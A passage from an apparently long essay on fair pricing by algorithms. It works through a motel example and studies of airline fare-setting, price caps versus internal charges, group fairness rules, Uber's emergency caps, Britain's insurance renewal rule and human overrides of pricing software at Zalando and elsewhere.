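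The motel's measure of harm has the same defect. Staff who do their job perfectly leave $200 of harm when the price is $60, while staff who do nothing leave $100 when it is $50. If the owner pays staff more for leaving less harm, the idle staff will earn more. She could correct for this by estimating how much harm each price would have caused without the staff, but that requires knowing how harm depends on the price. With that knowledge, she could have included harm in the pricing decision.

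So whoever chooses the price should answer for both results. This is difficult when one of the duties is hard to measure, but separating the duties is also difficult because they share a price. Holmstrom and Milgrom's caveat that quality and output can't always be separated is therefore most troublesome here.

### An airline with three departments and one fare

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence of what happens when several departments contribute to one price, although none of the departments it studied was responsible for fairness. It uses internal data from a large American airline and the models the airline used to set fares. The airline divides the work among network planning, pricing and revenue management, and each department supplies inputs to a formula, Expected Marginal Seat Revenue-b (EMSRb). The formula replaces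 one long problem, in which today's sales affect tomorrow's options, with a series of simpler ones.

The pricing department chooses a menu of fares for each flight. Revenue management forecasts demand, and the formula uses that forecast to decide how many seats to hold back for passengers who will pay more. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, reports that the method is popular because it is fast enough to price hundreds of thousands of flights a day, and that the airline's system is representative of those used by airlines around the world. The gaps between fares on the menu can exceed $100. When the airline would like to charge $100 more, half the average one-way fare, it does so only about 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the menu has no such fare.

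A simplified case with two fares, $200 and $300, shows how the forecast affects the number of seats offered at the lower fare. The airline should hold back a seat for a $300 passenger if the chance of selling it to one is more than two-thirds, since the seat is then worth more than $200 on average. Suppose the number of $300 passengers is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30. The chance of selling an eleventh seat at $300 is exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so the airline holds back ten. If revenue management inflates its forecast to anything from 1 to 60, the airline holds back 20, and ten fewer seats go on sale at $200.

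Hortaçsu and colleagues found errors in both departments' inputs. Walsh reports that the pricing department nearly always included a fare that was too low even by the airline's own estimates, because it drew up the menu without using those estimates. The airline could have taken in more money by selling fewer tickets at a higher price. Similarly, the motel would take in $2,400 from 60 rooms at $40, but $2,500 from 50 rooms at $50. Revenue management routinely forecast too much demand, which hid much of the pricing department's error because customers saw roughly 60% fewer underpriced tickets.

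The formula had its own faults. It treated each flight separately, although a traveller who finds the morning flight too expensive may take the afternoon one, and it didn't directly use competitors' prices.

To find out what these errors cost, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated how leisure and business travellers respond to fares, then simulated changes to the airline's practices. Correcting only one department's inputs did not raise revenue, probably because the errors partly cancel. If revenue management made its forecasts accurate, the airline would sell more tickets at fares it shouldn't have offered. If the pricing department removed those fares while the forecasts stayed too high, the airline might hold back seats that then went unsold. Each department was doing about as well as it could, given the formula and what the others did. Natan told Walsh that the prices resulted from teams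 choosing their best inputs when they were "unable to coordinate".

This matters for the motel because the test with $58, $60 and $62 assumed that the software had found the most profitable price. If somebody has been inflating its forecasts or has left a cheap rate on the menu, the actual price may be different, and the owner should look at how both profit and harm change around it. If she corrects one input without checking the others, she may make the price worse.

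The airline's passengers as a group, however, would not have gained from better coordination. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the fares that a single rational decision-maker would have set for the whole airline. Revenue was higher, but welfare, which counts passengers' gains as well as the airline's, was lower. The losses need not fall on every passenger. An earlier draft of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* estimated that coordinated and corrected inputs would lower fares for leisure travellers and raise them significantly for business travellers, with a net loss in welfare, though the published estimates may differ.

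These results come from a simulation of one airline and depend on estimates of demand, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. They are also little evidence of whether a separate fairness department protects customers, because the airline didn't have one. Natan speculated that the low fares might reflect a wish to build loyalty or avoid regulators' attention. If so, something like fairness may have influenced the menu even though it was nobody's formal duty.

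The airline example seems to conflict with the motel example because the single decision-maker has a different goal in each. The person who sets the motel's price and repairs together counts harm to guests, while the airline's imaginary decision-maker counts only revenue. Suppose poor coordination had led the motel's departments to charge $55. Profit would be $1,575 and harm $225, so the night would be worth $1,350. A consultant who fixed the coordination and raised the price to $60 would increase profit by $25 but lower the value of the night by $150. Before an owner combines her pricing duties, she should make sure the combined decision is also meant to reduce harm to guests.

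## Limiting or charging the software for harm it ignores

The motel's software charges $60 because its objective includes only profit. The owner can account for the harm to guests before the motel publishes the price, either by setting a price limit or by deducting an internal charge from the software's objective. She could also let a manager override a bad price afterwards, but somebody would have to notice it first.

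### Two ways to reach $50

On an ordinary night, the motel sells 100 − p rooms at a price of p dollars, and each room costs it $20. Once the price passes $40, the harm to guests is (p − 40)² dollars. The best price is $50. If the owner caps the price at $50, the software will charge $50, because profit keeps rising with the price until $60.

She could instead deduct $20 from the objective for every dollar of the price above $40. The software then maximizes (p − 20)(100 − p) − 20(p − 40). At $50, raising the price slightly adds profit at a rate of $20 per dollar, and the charge removes the same amount, so the software stops there too. The owner chose $20 because harm also rises by $20 per dollar when the price is $50.

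Nobody pays the charge. It comes to $200 for the night, twice the real harm of $100, but only its rate affects the price. The owner just has to remember that the night was worth $1,400 to her, not the software's score of $1,300.

Now suppose a festival comes to town and the motel can sell 140 − p rooms, while the owner's limit or charge stays as it was:

| Control on the busy night | Price | Profit | Harm | Value of the night |
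|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $3,600 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Limit of $50 | $50 | $2,700 | $100 | $2,600 |
| Charge of $20 | $70 | $3,500 | $900 | $2,600 |
| Best price | $60 | $3,200 | $400 | $2,800 |

The limit keeps the price too low, while the charge lets it rise too high. In this case both errors cost the owner the same amount, and either control prevents three-quarters of the $800 loss the owner would have by doing nothing.

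If she expects ordinary and busy nights equally often, she can do better by choosing a limit or charge that takes both into account. With a limit of $55 or a charge of $30, she loses an average of $50 a night compared with always setting the best price, rather than the $100 she loses with the original numbers.

A two-step charge would lead to the best price on both nights. If she deducts $20 for each dollar of the price between $40 and $55 and $40 for each dollar above $55, the software charges $50 on the ordinary night and $60 on the busy one. Deducting the harm itself, (p − 40)², would lead to the best price on every night, but she would have to know how much harm every price does. She learned little about the harm at $80 from her experiment with $58, $60 and $62.

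### When a limit beats a charge

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard analysis of this choice, Weitzman asked whether a planner should order a producer to supply a fixed amount of something, such as clean air, or set a price for it and let the producer decide how much to supply. The motel example is confusing because the thing to be controlled is itself a price. The limit on the room price corresponds to Weitzman's fixed quantity, and the internal charge corresponds to his price.

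If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result, as they did on the ordinary night. Weitzman also denies that either takes less information to set correctly. They differ only when something changes after the planner has chosen. In the motel's terms, his formula for the average advantage of a charge over a limit is

Δ = σ²(k − h) / 2k²

k is how sharply profit curves as the price changes, h is how sharply harm curves, and σ² is the variance of the owner's error in estimating how much profit a one-dollar price increase would add. A limit is better when harm curves more sharply than profit, and a charge is better when profit curves more sharply. At the motel both curvatures are 2, so Δ is zero and the limit and the charge worked equally well.

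Curvature matters because a charge lets the price follow demand, which is useful unless harm accelerates too quickly as the price rises. Two other harm formulas show this, both of which keep $50 as the best price on an ordinary night and $20 as the right charge. If harm is 2(p − 45)² above $45, the limit is worth $2,650 on the busy night and the charge only $2,250, because the charge still lets the price rise to $70. If harm is ½(p − 30)² above $30, it accelerates more slowly, and on the same night the charge is worth $2,700 and the limit $2,500.

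When profit hardly changes with the price, a small error in the charge can also cause a large error in the price. At the motel, a charge that is $10 too low raises the price by $5. If profit curved a quarter as sharply, the same mistake would raise it by $20. Weitzman suspects that charges go disastrously wrong more often than limits, and that planners who are unsure of the curves will often prefer limits for this reason.

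Uncertainty about the harm favours neither the limit nor the charge, at least approximately, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about profit. But in an emergency, harm and profit rise together. Suppose a fire rather than a festival fills the motel, and each dollar above $40 does an extra $40 of harm because the guests have nowhere else to go. The best price on this busy night is $50 again. The limit is worth $2,200 and the charge $1,400. Software that only has booking data can't distinguish the fire from the festival, so under a fixed charge it would set a price of $70 on both nights.

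Weitzman reaches a similar conclusion about emergencies, where he thinks it is unwise to "fool around" with prices. In his example, a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them is inefficient, since some airlines could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster.

A limit also suits a legal ceiling, because a charge would only make breaking the law less profitable. Weitzman adds that a fixed requirement has a practical advantage when a pass-or-fail test is easy but exact measurement isn't. For example, anyone can check whether the hotel charged more than $220.

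The comparison favors limits more than Weitzman's model does in one respect, because his planner orders an exact quantity, whereas a price limit is only a ceiling. On a quiet night, when the motel can sell only 50 − p rooms, an order to charge $50 would leave it empty, but under a $50 limit the software still charges $35.

Weitzman's argument favors charges more strongly when one planner controls many producers whose costs vary independently, but it requires the producers' outputs to substitute for each other. The 40-hotel chain seems to meet the first condition, and a single charge would let its busiest hotels raise their prices most. The chain's general reputation might depend on its average price, in which case a cheap night in one city could make up for an expensive one in another. But low rates in Sacramento don't make up for the harm to a guest who feels cheated in Los Angeles.

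Weitzman also observes that companies hardly ever run themselves by internal charges. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale in the 1960s and went back to ordinary planning. This is some evidence against the method, though he admits it isn't conclusive. The evidence may not apply well to software, because software lacks the reasons managers have to misreport their costs.

The owner can avoid much of the problem by changing the control when conditions change. Weitzman notes that if a planner could adjust continually and producers responded at once, it would no longer matter which method she used. The motel's best limit is (100 + a)/4, where a is the number of rooms it could sell at a price of zero. This gives $50 when a is 100 and $60 when it is 140. The software already estimates a, so it could update the limit every night. But an inflated forecast would then loosen the limit too,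 and in a fire the limit would rise when it should stay fixed. The owner would still need a fixed ceiling for emergencies.

### Equal prices that shut customers out

So far every guest has paid the same price on a given night. Many fairness duties are about differences between groups, and there the owner has to decide what should be equal. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a seller who can charge two groups different prices, and define four kinds of fairness:

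- **Price:** both groups pay the same.
- **Demand:** the same share of each group buys.
- **Surplus:** the average member of each group gains equally, where a buyer's gain is what the product is worth to her minus what she pays, and everyone else's gain is zero.
- **No-purchase valuation:** the people who don't buy would have been willing to pay the same amount, on average, in each group.

Suppose a larger motel, with rooms to spare and the same $20 cost per room, has two kinds of customer. Sixty are students, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from nothing to $60. The other 180 are business travellers, whose limits are spread evenly from nothing to $180. At a common price of $30, half the students would book, compared with five-sixths of the business travellers, so equal prices produce unequal demand. Cohen and colleagues prove that no seller can satisfy all four definitions if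 the groups value the product differently on average. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does here, only the price and no-purchase valuation definitions can hold together.

The owner therefore has to choose one. The table shows the most profitable prices under several rules, leaving aside any resentment:

| Rule | Students pay | Business travellers pay | Profit | Guests' total gain | Profit plus gain |
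|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $100 | $6,800 | $3,400 | $10,200 |
| Prices may differ by at most $40 | $50 | $90 | $6,600 | $4,100 | $10,700 |
| Everyone pays the same | $100, so none book | $100 | $6,400 | $3,200 | $9,600 |
| The same share of each group books | $34 | $102 | $6,760 | $3,380 | $10,140 |

Complete price equality gives the lowest total and leaves nobody better off than they would be with no rule. The students lose their rooms, the business travellers pay what they paid before, and the motel loses $400. The motel could keep some students by charging everyone less than $60, but its profit would then be below $4,800.

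Narrowing the gap between the two prices by g dollars costs the motel g²/2 in profit, and serving the students at the most profitable price earns it $400. Once the rule narrows the gap by more than about $28, the motel earns more by not serving the students. Cohen and colleagues find that a seller stops serving the poorer group at a smaller reduction in the gap when the richer group is a larger part of the market or would pay much more. In one of their examples, the seller does so when the rule closes only about a fifth of the gap.

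The milder price rule raises the total by $500, but students pay $10 more under it. That rule works if the owner wanted to stop the motel overcharging business travellers. If she wanted to help students, she has chosen the wrong definition of fairness, and the demand rule would serve them better even though it lowers the total by $60. Cohen and colleagues show that demand fairness always reduces the total with straight-line demand, while a little price fairness always increases it. Those totals give a dollar the same weight whoever gains it, which an owner concerned about fairness may not want.

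Their computer tests with other demand curves gave broadly similar results. But the model leaves out competitors, and a rival motel might take the students. It also assumes that the seller already knows what each group will pay. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* drops that assumption, so the software must learn demand while keeping the price gap within a limit. In the worst case, the revenue it loses over T periods, compared with software that knows demand from the start, grows at least as fast as T to the power 4/5. At exactly that rate, 32 times as many periods bring 16 times the total loss, which only halves the loss per period. A chain that adds such a rule can expect its software to learn slowly.

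### Uber's emergency caps

Uber raises its fares when there are more riders than drivers, a practice known as surge pricing. After Hurricane Sandy, critics accused it of price gouging. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its prices in emergencies. The agreement was to last three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, and Fortune (2014) reported that Uber planned a similar policy for the whole country.

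New York law already banned "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during abnormal disruptions of the market, but software can't apply that phrase. Uber's agreement with the New York attorney general turned it into a number. According to City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*, the cap follows the normal range of Uber's prices over the previous 60 days, leaving out the three highest. VentureBeat adds that days with emergencies don't count. For example, if the highest fares on the four busiest days were 4.5, 4, 3.2 and 2.8 times the base fare, the cap would be 2.8 times the base fare.

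Uber announced that same figure as its cap for a winter storm called Juno. Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reports that fares on some nights could reach nine times the normal rate, so the cap ruled out the most extreme prices. In another snow emergency, Digital Trends reported caps of 3.5 times the normal rate for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 for Uber Black. The caps ran from 8 a.m. on a Saturday until the mayor declared the emergency over, so the software didn't have to determine when the disruption began or ended.

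These limits are much looser than California's 10%. Under a cap of 2.8 times its ordinary rate, the hotel near Los Angeles could have charged $560 on January 11. Most of the Canadians who objected to a 33% rise in the price of snow shovels would presumably object to a 180% rise in the price of a ride in the snow. The caps may satisfy the law, but much of the duty to price fairly would remain unmet.

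Basing a cap on the firm's own past prices also rewards volatility, since a firm that surges more often on ordinary days gets a higher cap. Leaving out the three highest prices prevents one or two unusual nights from setting the cap, but a firm that regularly charges high prices still gets a higher cap.

The usual objection to a cap is that it leaves people without cars. View from the Wing's *Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies* argues that drivers won't go out in a snowstorm unless they earn more. If the number of drivers were 30 times the fare multiple, a cap of 2.8 times the base fare would bring out 84 drivers, while a fare of four times the base would bring out 120. The post offers no data on how strongly drivers respond to higher fares, and the caps still let them earn much more than usual. The argument is sound within those limits, but it applies less to hotels,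 which can't add rooms for the night at any price.

Where it does apply, the owner has to count the harm to people who can't get a ride as well as the harm to those who pay too much. She could also cap what riders pay and use the firm's own money to give drivers a bonus, which would separate the fare's effect on riders from its effect on drivers.

### The British rule on renewal prices

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that insurers were raising the price of home and motor policies each year for customers who stayed, a practice it called price walking. Most insurers' pricing systems used complex techniques to find the customers least likely to leave and charge them more, as a profit objective requires.

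Since January 1, 2022, an insurer may not offer a renewing customer a higher price than it would offer an equivalent new customer. Because the limit is the insurer's own price for new customers, the insurer can comply by lowering the renewal price or by raising the new-customer price. The FCA hoped that competition for new customers would keep new-customer prices down.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, examined a large sample of policies for the regulator. These are the average prices, without any adjustment for inflation:

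| Market and customers | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In the home market, the gap between what existing and new customers paid roughly halved, from £95.38 to £49.17. Nearly all of the change came from new customers paying more. But inflation was high in those years, so a steady price for existing customers was a cut in real terms.

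Existing motor customers are safer drivers on average and should pay less. Before the rule, insurers charged them extra for staying, which hid most of that difference. The growth in the gap between the two groups, from £20.76 to £109.19, therefore does not by itself show that the rule failed. Because the gap can mislead, Chan and colleagues also looked at insurers' expected profit margins, which used to rise steeply the longer a customer stayed and now rise much less.

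To separate the rule's effect from inflation, they compared groups of policies that had been subject to price walking with groups that hadn't. The rule lowered motor prices by an estimated £6.63 per policy (plausible range £0.68 to £12.59). Over ten years, that would save motorists about £1.6 billion, less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no statistically significant effect on home prices, although the FCA had expected the rule to save home customers another £1.7 billion. Home customers may still have saved an amount too small for the method to detect.

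The rule achieved its narrow aim fairly well, but it is harder to say whom it helped, because Chan and colleagues had data on policies rather than people. The winners may have been vulnerable customers who found it hard to shop around, or wealthy ones who didn't bother to. Some of the losers may have been poor customers who used to switch every year for the cheapest deal. In the motel example, the milder price rule also raised the lower price, and whether that was fair depended on who had been paying it.

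An insurer could also comply with the rule but save money by offering worse cover. The evidence is mixed. Payouts stayed stable and home policies had higher cover limits, but motorists had to pay more of each claim themselves, and the study can't show whether the rule caused that.

Insurers had to do more than write the limit into their pricing systems to comply. A senior manager at each insurer has to confirm every year that the firm is obeying the rule, and insurers send the FCA data on what customers pay according to how long they have been with the firm. Most of the breaches that supervisors found were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. Small firms that answered a voluntary survey reported spending an average of £5 million to set up their compliance, more than twice the FCA's estimate, though the firms with the highest costs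 may have been the most likely to answer.

Supervisors also had to work out which differences were breaches. Customers who ignore price when they first buy tend to stay longer, so average margins can be higher among long-standing customers even if the insurer never charges anyone more for staying. A hotel chain that promised regular guests the first-time rate would face the same difficulty, because it would have to calculate what each regular would have paid as a new guest.

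### Letting software forecast and one person decide

Limits and charges both let the software set the price. The owner could instead have the software only forecast how many rooms the motel will sell at each price, and have one person weigh profit against harm and set the price.

On the busy night, the software forecasts that the motel will sell 140 − p rooms at a price of p dollars. Given this forecast, an owner who cares only about profit chooses $80, one who counts harm in full chooses $60, and one who counts it double chooses about $53. Although their prices differ, none of them would gain from a different forecast.

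Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make this argument about predictions in general in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that wanting a fairer result is a reason to use a prediction differently, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not to change the prediction itself. They show that letting an algorithm use variables such as race can make college admissions both fairer and more efficient. Removing such variables, which many people regard as fair, may therefore do harm.

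Putting fairness into the forecast can leave the motel short of staff. Suppose the owner tells the software to expect 100 − p bookings on the busy night, so that it will charge less. The software charges $60, which is the right price, but it predicts that the motel will sell 40 rooms. The motel actually sells 80, and the manager has brought in only half the cleaners she needs. The airline whose inflated forecasts covered up its low fares had a similar problem.

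This division also makes the software's duty easier to measure. If someone else sets the price, the software can't choose prices that make its own forecasts come true, so the owner can judge the software by comparing its forecasts with actual sales.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the argument assumes the software is predicting the right thing. They describe a system meant to direct the sickest patients in American hospitals to extra care. It predicted what patients would cost, because cost was convenient to measure, and this produced large racial disparities in who got the care. Adjusting the decision later cannot easily recover health information that the forecast never contained. Similarly, a hotel's booking forecast predicts how many people will pay $260 for a room during a fire, but not how many of them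 have lost their homes.

They also distinguish three reasons a prediction may differ between groups. If a hotel's software predicts that guests from one country will pay $20 more, the difference may be real, the hotel may be measuring the wrong outcome, or it may have too few records of those guests to estimate well. Better data can fix the last two problems. If the difference is real, the owner has to decide whether the hotel should profit from it, and she can't settle that by making the forecast less accurate.

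These papers are mostly about choosing people, such as job applicants or defendants awaiting trial. Pricing differs because the software can only learn how guests respond to prices that the motel has charged. If the owner never charges more than $50, the software's forecasts of what would happen at $60 will be poor. Fairness therefore changes which data the software gets, even though it needn't change how the software learns from that data.

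The decision also has to be made by someone who wants both results. Rambachan and colleagues note that a hospital or an insurer may want to predict cost because it aims for profit, even if society cares about health. In that case, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020) recommends that regulators make firms disclose their algorithms and otherwise leave the training unregulated. The British insurance rule partly follows this approach. It limits what insurers may charge loyal customers but doesn't stop them from predicting who will stay.

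Nobody at a hotel that sets 1,500 prices a day can weigh each one. In practice the owner would decide once how much weight to give harm, perhaps as a charge that rises with the price, and let the software apply it every night. This is much like the internal charge she started with, except that one person now answers for both the profit and the harm, and can no longer say the software was responsible for the price.

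## Letting people override the software

A rule fixed in advance will be wrong on nights the owner didn't foresee. Under an internal charge, for example, the motel's software sets the same $70 price during a fire as during a festival. A manager who has seen the smoke can override that price, replacing it with $50. The override helps only if the manager notices the price in time and wants to lower it. There is now decent evidence about what managers do with this power, and the largest experiments took place at an online clothes shop.

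### Two experiments at Zalando

Zalando sells fashion to more than 50 million customers in 25 countries. Its software chooses a discount between 0 and 70% for each product in each country. Every week it forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and looks for the discounts that earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Price limits, such as a maximum change from one week to the next, protect the company from wild forecasts.

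Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a different discount. They can only lower a price, and their discount applies in every country. Pricing managers approve or reject these proposals country by country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business plan and don't consider individual prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

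An average product category contains about 39,000 products. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take 108 hours, so category managers pick out the products they think the software has priced badly. They may know that a style is going out of fashion before the sales data show it. They may also distrust the software because they can't follow how it sets prices, and interviews at the company confirmed that some do.

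To limit the risk to the business in the first experiment, Huelden and colleagues ranked the proposed overrides by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price, and kept only the worse half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides on randomly chosen groups of these products and applied them as usual to the others. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

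The second experiment included about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, good or bad. The table shows the effect on products for which managers had proposed a lower price:

| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the half predicted to be worse | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
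| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Second experiment: the half predicted to be worse | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11%, not significant |
| Second experiment: the half predicted to be better | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Profit can rise while revenue falls sharply if the discount had pushed the price close to or below cost. Suppose a shirt costs Zalando €21. At €20, Zalando sells 100 shirts, brings in €2,000 and loses €100. At €26, it sells 35 shirts, brings in €910 and makes a €175 profit.

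Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the original profit or loss, which gives a 275% rise for the shirt. Their figure of 237% is hard to interpret for the same reason. When they split the products in the first experiment by predicted quality, one half would have made a profit with the overrides in place and the other half a loss. The two partly cancelled out, leaving a small total to divide by.

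The second experiment is the better guide to what overrides are worth overall. Blocking all of them probably didn't help. Profit fell by an estimated 13%, which could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. But blocking the better half of the overrides clearly cost the company money, so the category managers did have knowledge that the software lacked.

The evidence against the worse half of overrides is weaker than the first experiment suggests. The second experiment blocked the same kind of override and found a gain of only 11%, which could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but even the top of the plausible range is only about 30%. Both experiments were also short. Managers often cut a price to clear stock that isn't selling. If Zalando blocks the cut, it may have to sell the same stock for even less a month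 later, and a two-week experiment would miss that loss.

One problem with the bad overrides was that they were the same in every country. A coat may need a discount in one country and none in another, and when Zalando blocked the overrides, its prices varied more between countries. The good overrides may have worked because people could go beyond the software's limits. Huelden and colleagues believe that software should provide a safe price within its limits, and that people should break those limits when they have a good reason and a forecast supports the override. This makes sense for limits that protect a firm from its own forecasts, but a limit that protects guests, such as the $220 ceiling in an emergency, should apply to the manager too.

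### Hotel managers, salespeople and pharmacists

Zalando's software sets the price unless somebody intervenes. In the family-run hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, the old price stays until the manager changes it, which she seldom does. They estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2%, compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set prices directly would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of that gain would have come from changing prices more often.

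Garcia and colleagues infer that these managers could obtain very precise information about the right price but rarely used it, because doing so takes time. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes the same problem as the software making more recommendations than a manager can deal with.

The advice may also be exaggerated, because the firm that supplies it wants managers to update their prices and a dramatic recommendation is more likely to make them act. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommended changes are about 1.2 times as large as they should be, so if the best price is $10 higher, the software recommends a rise of $12. Managers seem to expect this. When they enter their own price, they change it by an average of 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. The exaggeration is inferred from an economic model, and nobody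 has observed the supplier doing it.

The most worrying result for fairness is that when the recommendation differed from the current price by more than 10%, managers who changed the price copied the recommendation 95% of the time. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to workload, because even a busy manager responds to a large recommended change but only has time to click. The rise from $200 to $260 on January 7 was 30%, so it was the sort of recommendation that managers tend to accept as it stands.

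Salespeople have more reason to think about each price, because they talk to the customer. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a statistical model of each salesperson from her own past prices. Over eight working days, the company randomly chose which quotes came with the model's price as advice, which the salesperson could accept, adjust or ignore. Profit was 11% higher on the quotes with advice, or about $11 more per item quoted.

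The model contained only what it had learned from the salesperson's own pricing. It helped because it was consistent, while she was inconsistent, for instance charging different prices in similar circumstances. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated other arrangements. Using the model's price for every quote would raise expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. Sending each quote to either the model or a salesperson, whichever was likely to do better, would raise it by 7.8%. The quotes sent to people were the more complex ones, such as orders with many items. A wildfire is complex in this sense, so the result gives some support to keeping a person involved on unusual nights.

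A Chinese pharmacy chain got worse results when it let ten store managers set the prices of 48 drugs within a range. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports that the managers did little for two months and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. Prices rose an average of 5.7% and sales fell 7.5%, so the stores lost revenue. The paper finds that the effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with few competitors nearby.

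These managers misjudged their store's revenue even though they earned a commission on it. Their mistakes also fell on the customers with the fewest alternatives, which most people in the Canadian surveys would have called unfair.

In follow-up laboratory experiments, people playing store managers raised prices too. The increases were larger when they had to click a button to see how customers would respond than when the screen showed it from the start. A hotel that wants its manager to consider guests should probably put the relevant facts beside the price.

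### Lower prices without any concern for customers

People like having an override whether or not they use it well. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 300 participants played in pairs as rival firms selling the same product. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerized customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no more than 4. One group set its own prices. A second group could hand all its pricing to software at the start of each of five games, and a third could take the software's advice but override it in any round.

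On average, 53% of participants chose to use the software when they had to give up control, and 82% did when they could override it. The share ranged from 45 to 86%, depending on the group and the game. The software was designed to keep prices high. It charged 4 until the rival undercut it, then dropped to 1 until both firms were charging 1, and then returned to 4. If both firms followed it, they would share the highest possible profit.

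Participants who could override the software's recommendations often did. When it recommended 4, they chose another price in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they often charged more, which prolonged the price war because the software would end it only after both firms charged 1. By the last game, the average market price was about 3.1 among participants without software, 2.7 among those who could delegate fully and 2.2 among those who could override.

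So customers did best when people could override the software, although no participant was assigned to protect customers. Normann and colleagues attribute the low prices to mistrust of particular recommendations and to participants who seemed to want to beat their rival even at a cost to themselves. An owner whose manager cuts prices therefore can't assume that the manager is thinking about fairness.

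### How an override changes the next recommendation

An override changes tonight's price and also the data the software learns from. Suppose the motel always charges $60 and always sells 40 rooms. Two descriptions of demand fit these sales. If the motel would sell 100 − p rooms at a price of p dollars, the most profitable price is $60. If it would sell 160 − 2p rooms, the most profitable price is $50. The software can't learn which description is right from more nights at $60, however many there are. If the manager overrides the price to $50 on one ordinary night, the motel will sell either 50 rooms or 60, and the software can learn which description is right.

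Now suppose she cuts the price to $50 only when roadworks keep travellers away and ten fewer people want a room at any price. Demand is then 90 − p, so the motel again sells 40 rooms. The software's data will show 40 rooms sold at $60 and 40 at $50. If the data don't include the roadworks, the software will estimate that price has no effect on demand, and her sensible price cuts will lead it to recommend higher prices.

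*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, summarizes a 2026 model by Maxime Cohen, who works there, and three co-authors. In the model, a person and software together can earn more than either would alone, but only if the person's judgment differs enough from the software's to improve its learning and is not so biased that it spoils the software's advice. Early overrides are useful mainly because of what the software learns from them, while later ones are most useful when they correct its mistakes.

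A manager concerned with fairness has no reason to time her overrides this way, since an evacuation can happen in the software's first week or its fifth year. Her overrides may also skew the software's later recommendations. If she holds the price at $220 during the fires and the hotel fills up, software that has no data on the fires will record that the hotel sold out at $220 on a Saturday in January. Next January it may recommend more than $200 for an ordinary Saturday.

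*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes the person more simply. She accepts the recommended price with some probability and otherwise substitutes the price she prefers. If the probability is 1, the software has full control, and if it is 0, she does. The probability depends on the circumstances but not on the recommendation, so she is as likely to accept $260 as $220 on the same night. This may be a reasonable simplification for studying how software learns, but a manager who behaved this way would not help keep prices fair.

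### Overrides that lose money on purpose

These studies evaluate overrides mainly by profit, revenue or price, so they don't show whether people who can override software protect fairness or customers' trust. Protecting those is the reason for giving the hotel's manager an override.

Huelden and colleagues recommend that other companies use their ranking of overrides to block bad ones. On an ordinary night, the motel earns less profit at $50 than at $60, though $50 is the better price once harm to guests is counted. A company that ranked overrides by expected profit would treat the cut to $50 as a bad override and might block it. It would approve an override that raised the price for people who had nowhere else to go. A company can sensibly use this filter on overrides meant to increase profit, but it has to exempt those with another purpose.

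The same private information can also lead to opposite decisions. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer describe a salesperson who realizes during a phone call that an order is urgent and the client will pay more. A hotel manager who hears that a caller's house has burned down similarly learns that the caller urgently needs a room and may pay more for it. She may charge less because of it, but a manager trained and paid to earn revenue may charge more.

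Even the price cuts at Zalando have an unclear effect on trust. Customers who bought at the lower price presumably liked it, but those who had just paid full price may not have. In Anderson and Simester's catalogue experiment, the orders lost from such customers built up over 28 months.

The studies do provide evidence about attention, which any duty requires. If hotel managers accept most large changes without checking them when their own family's income is at stake, they are unlikely to check more carefully on behalf of strangers, unless the owner changes the job.

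### The case against letting people decide

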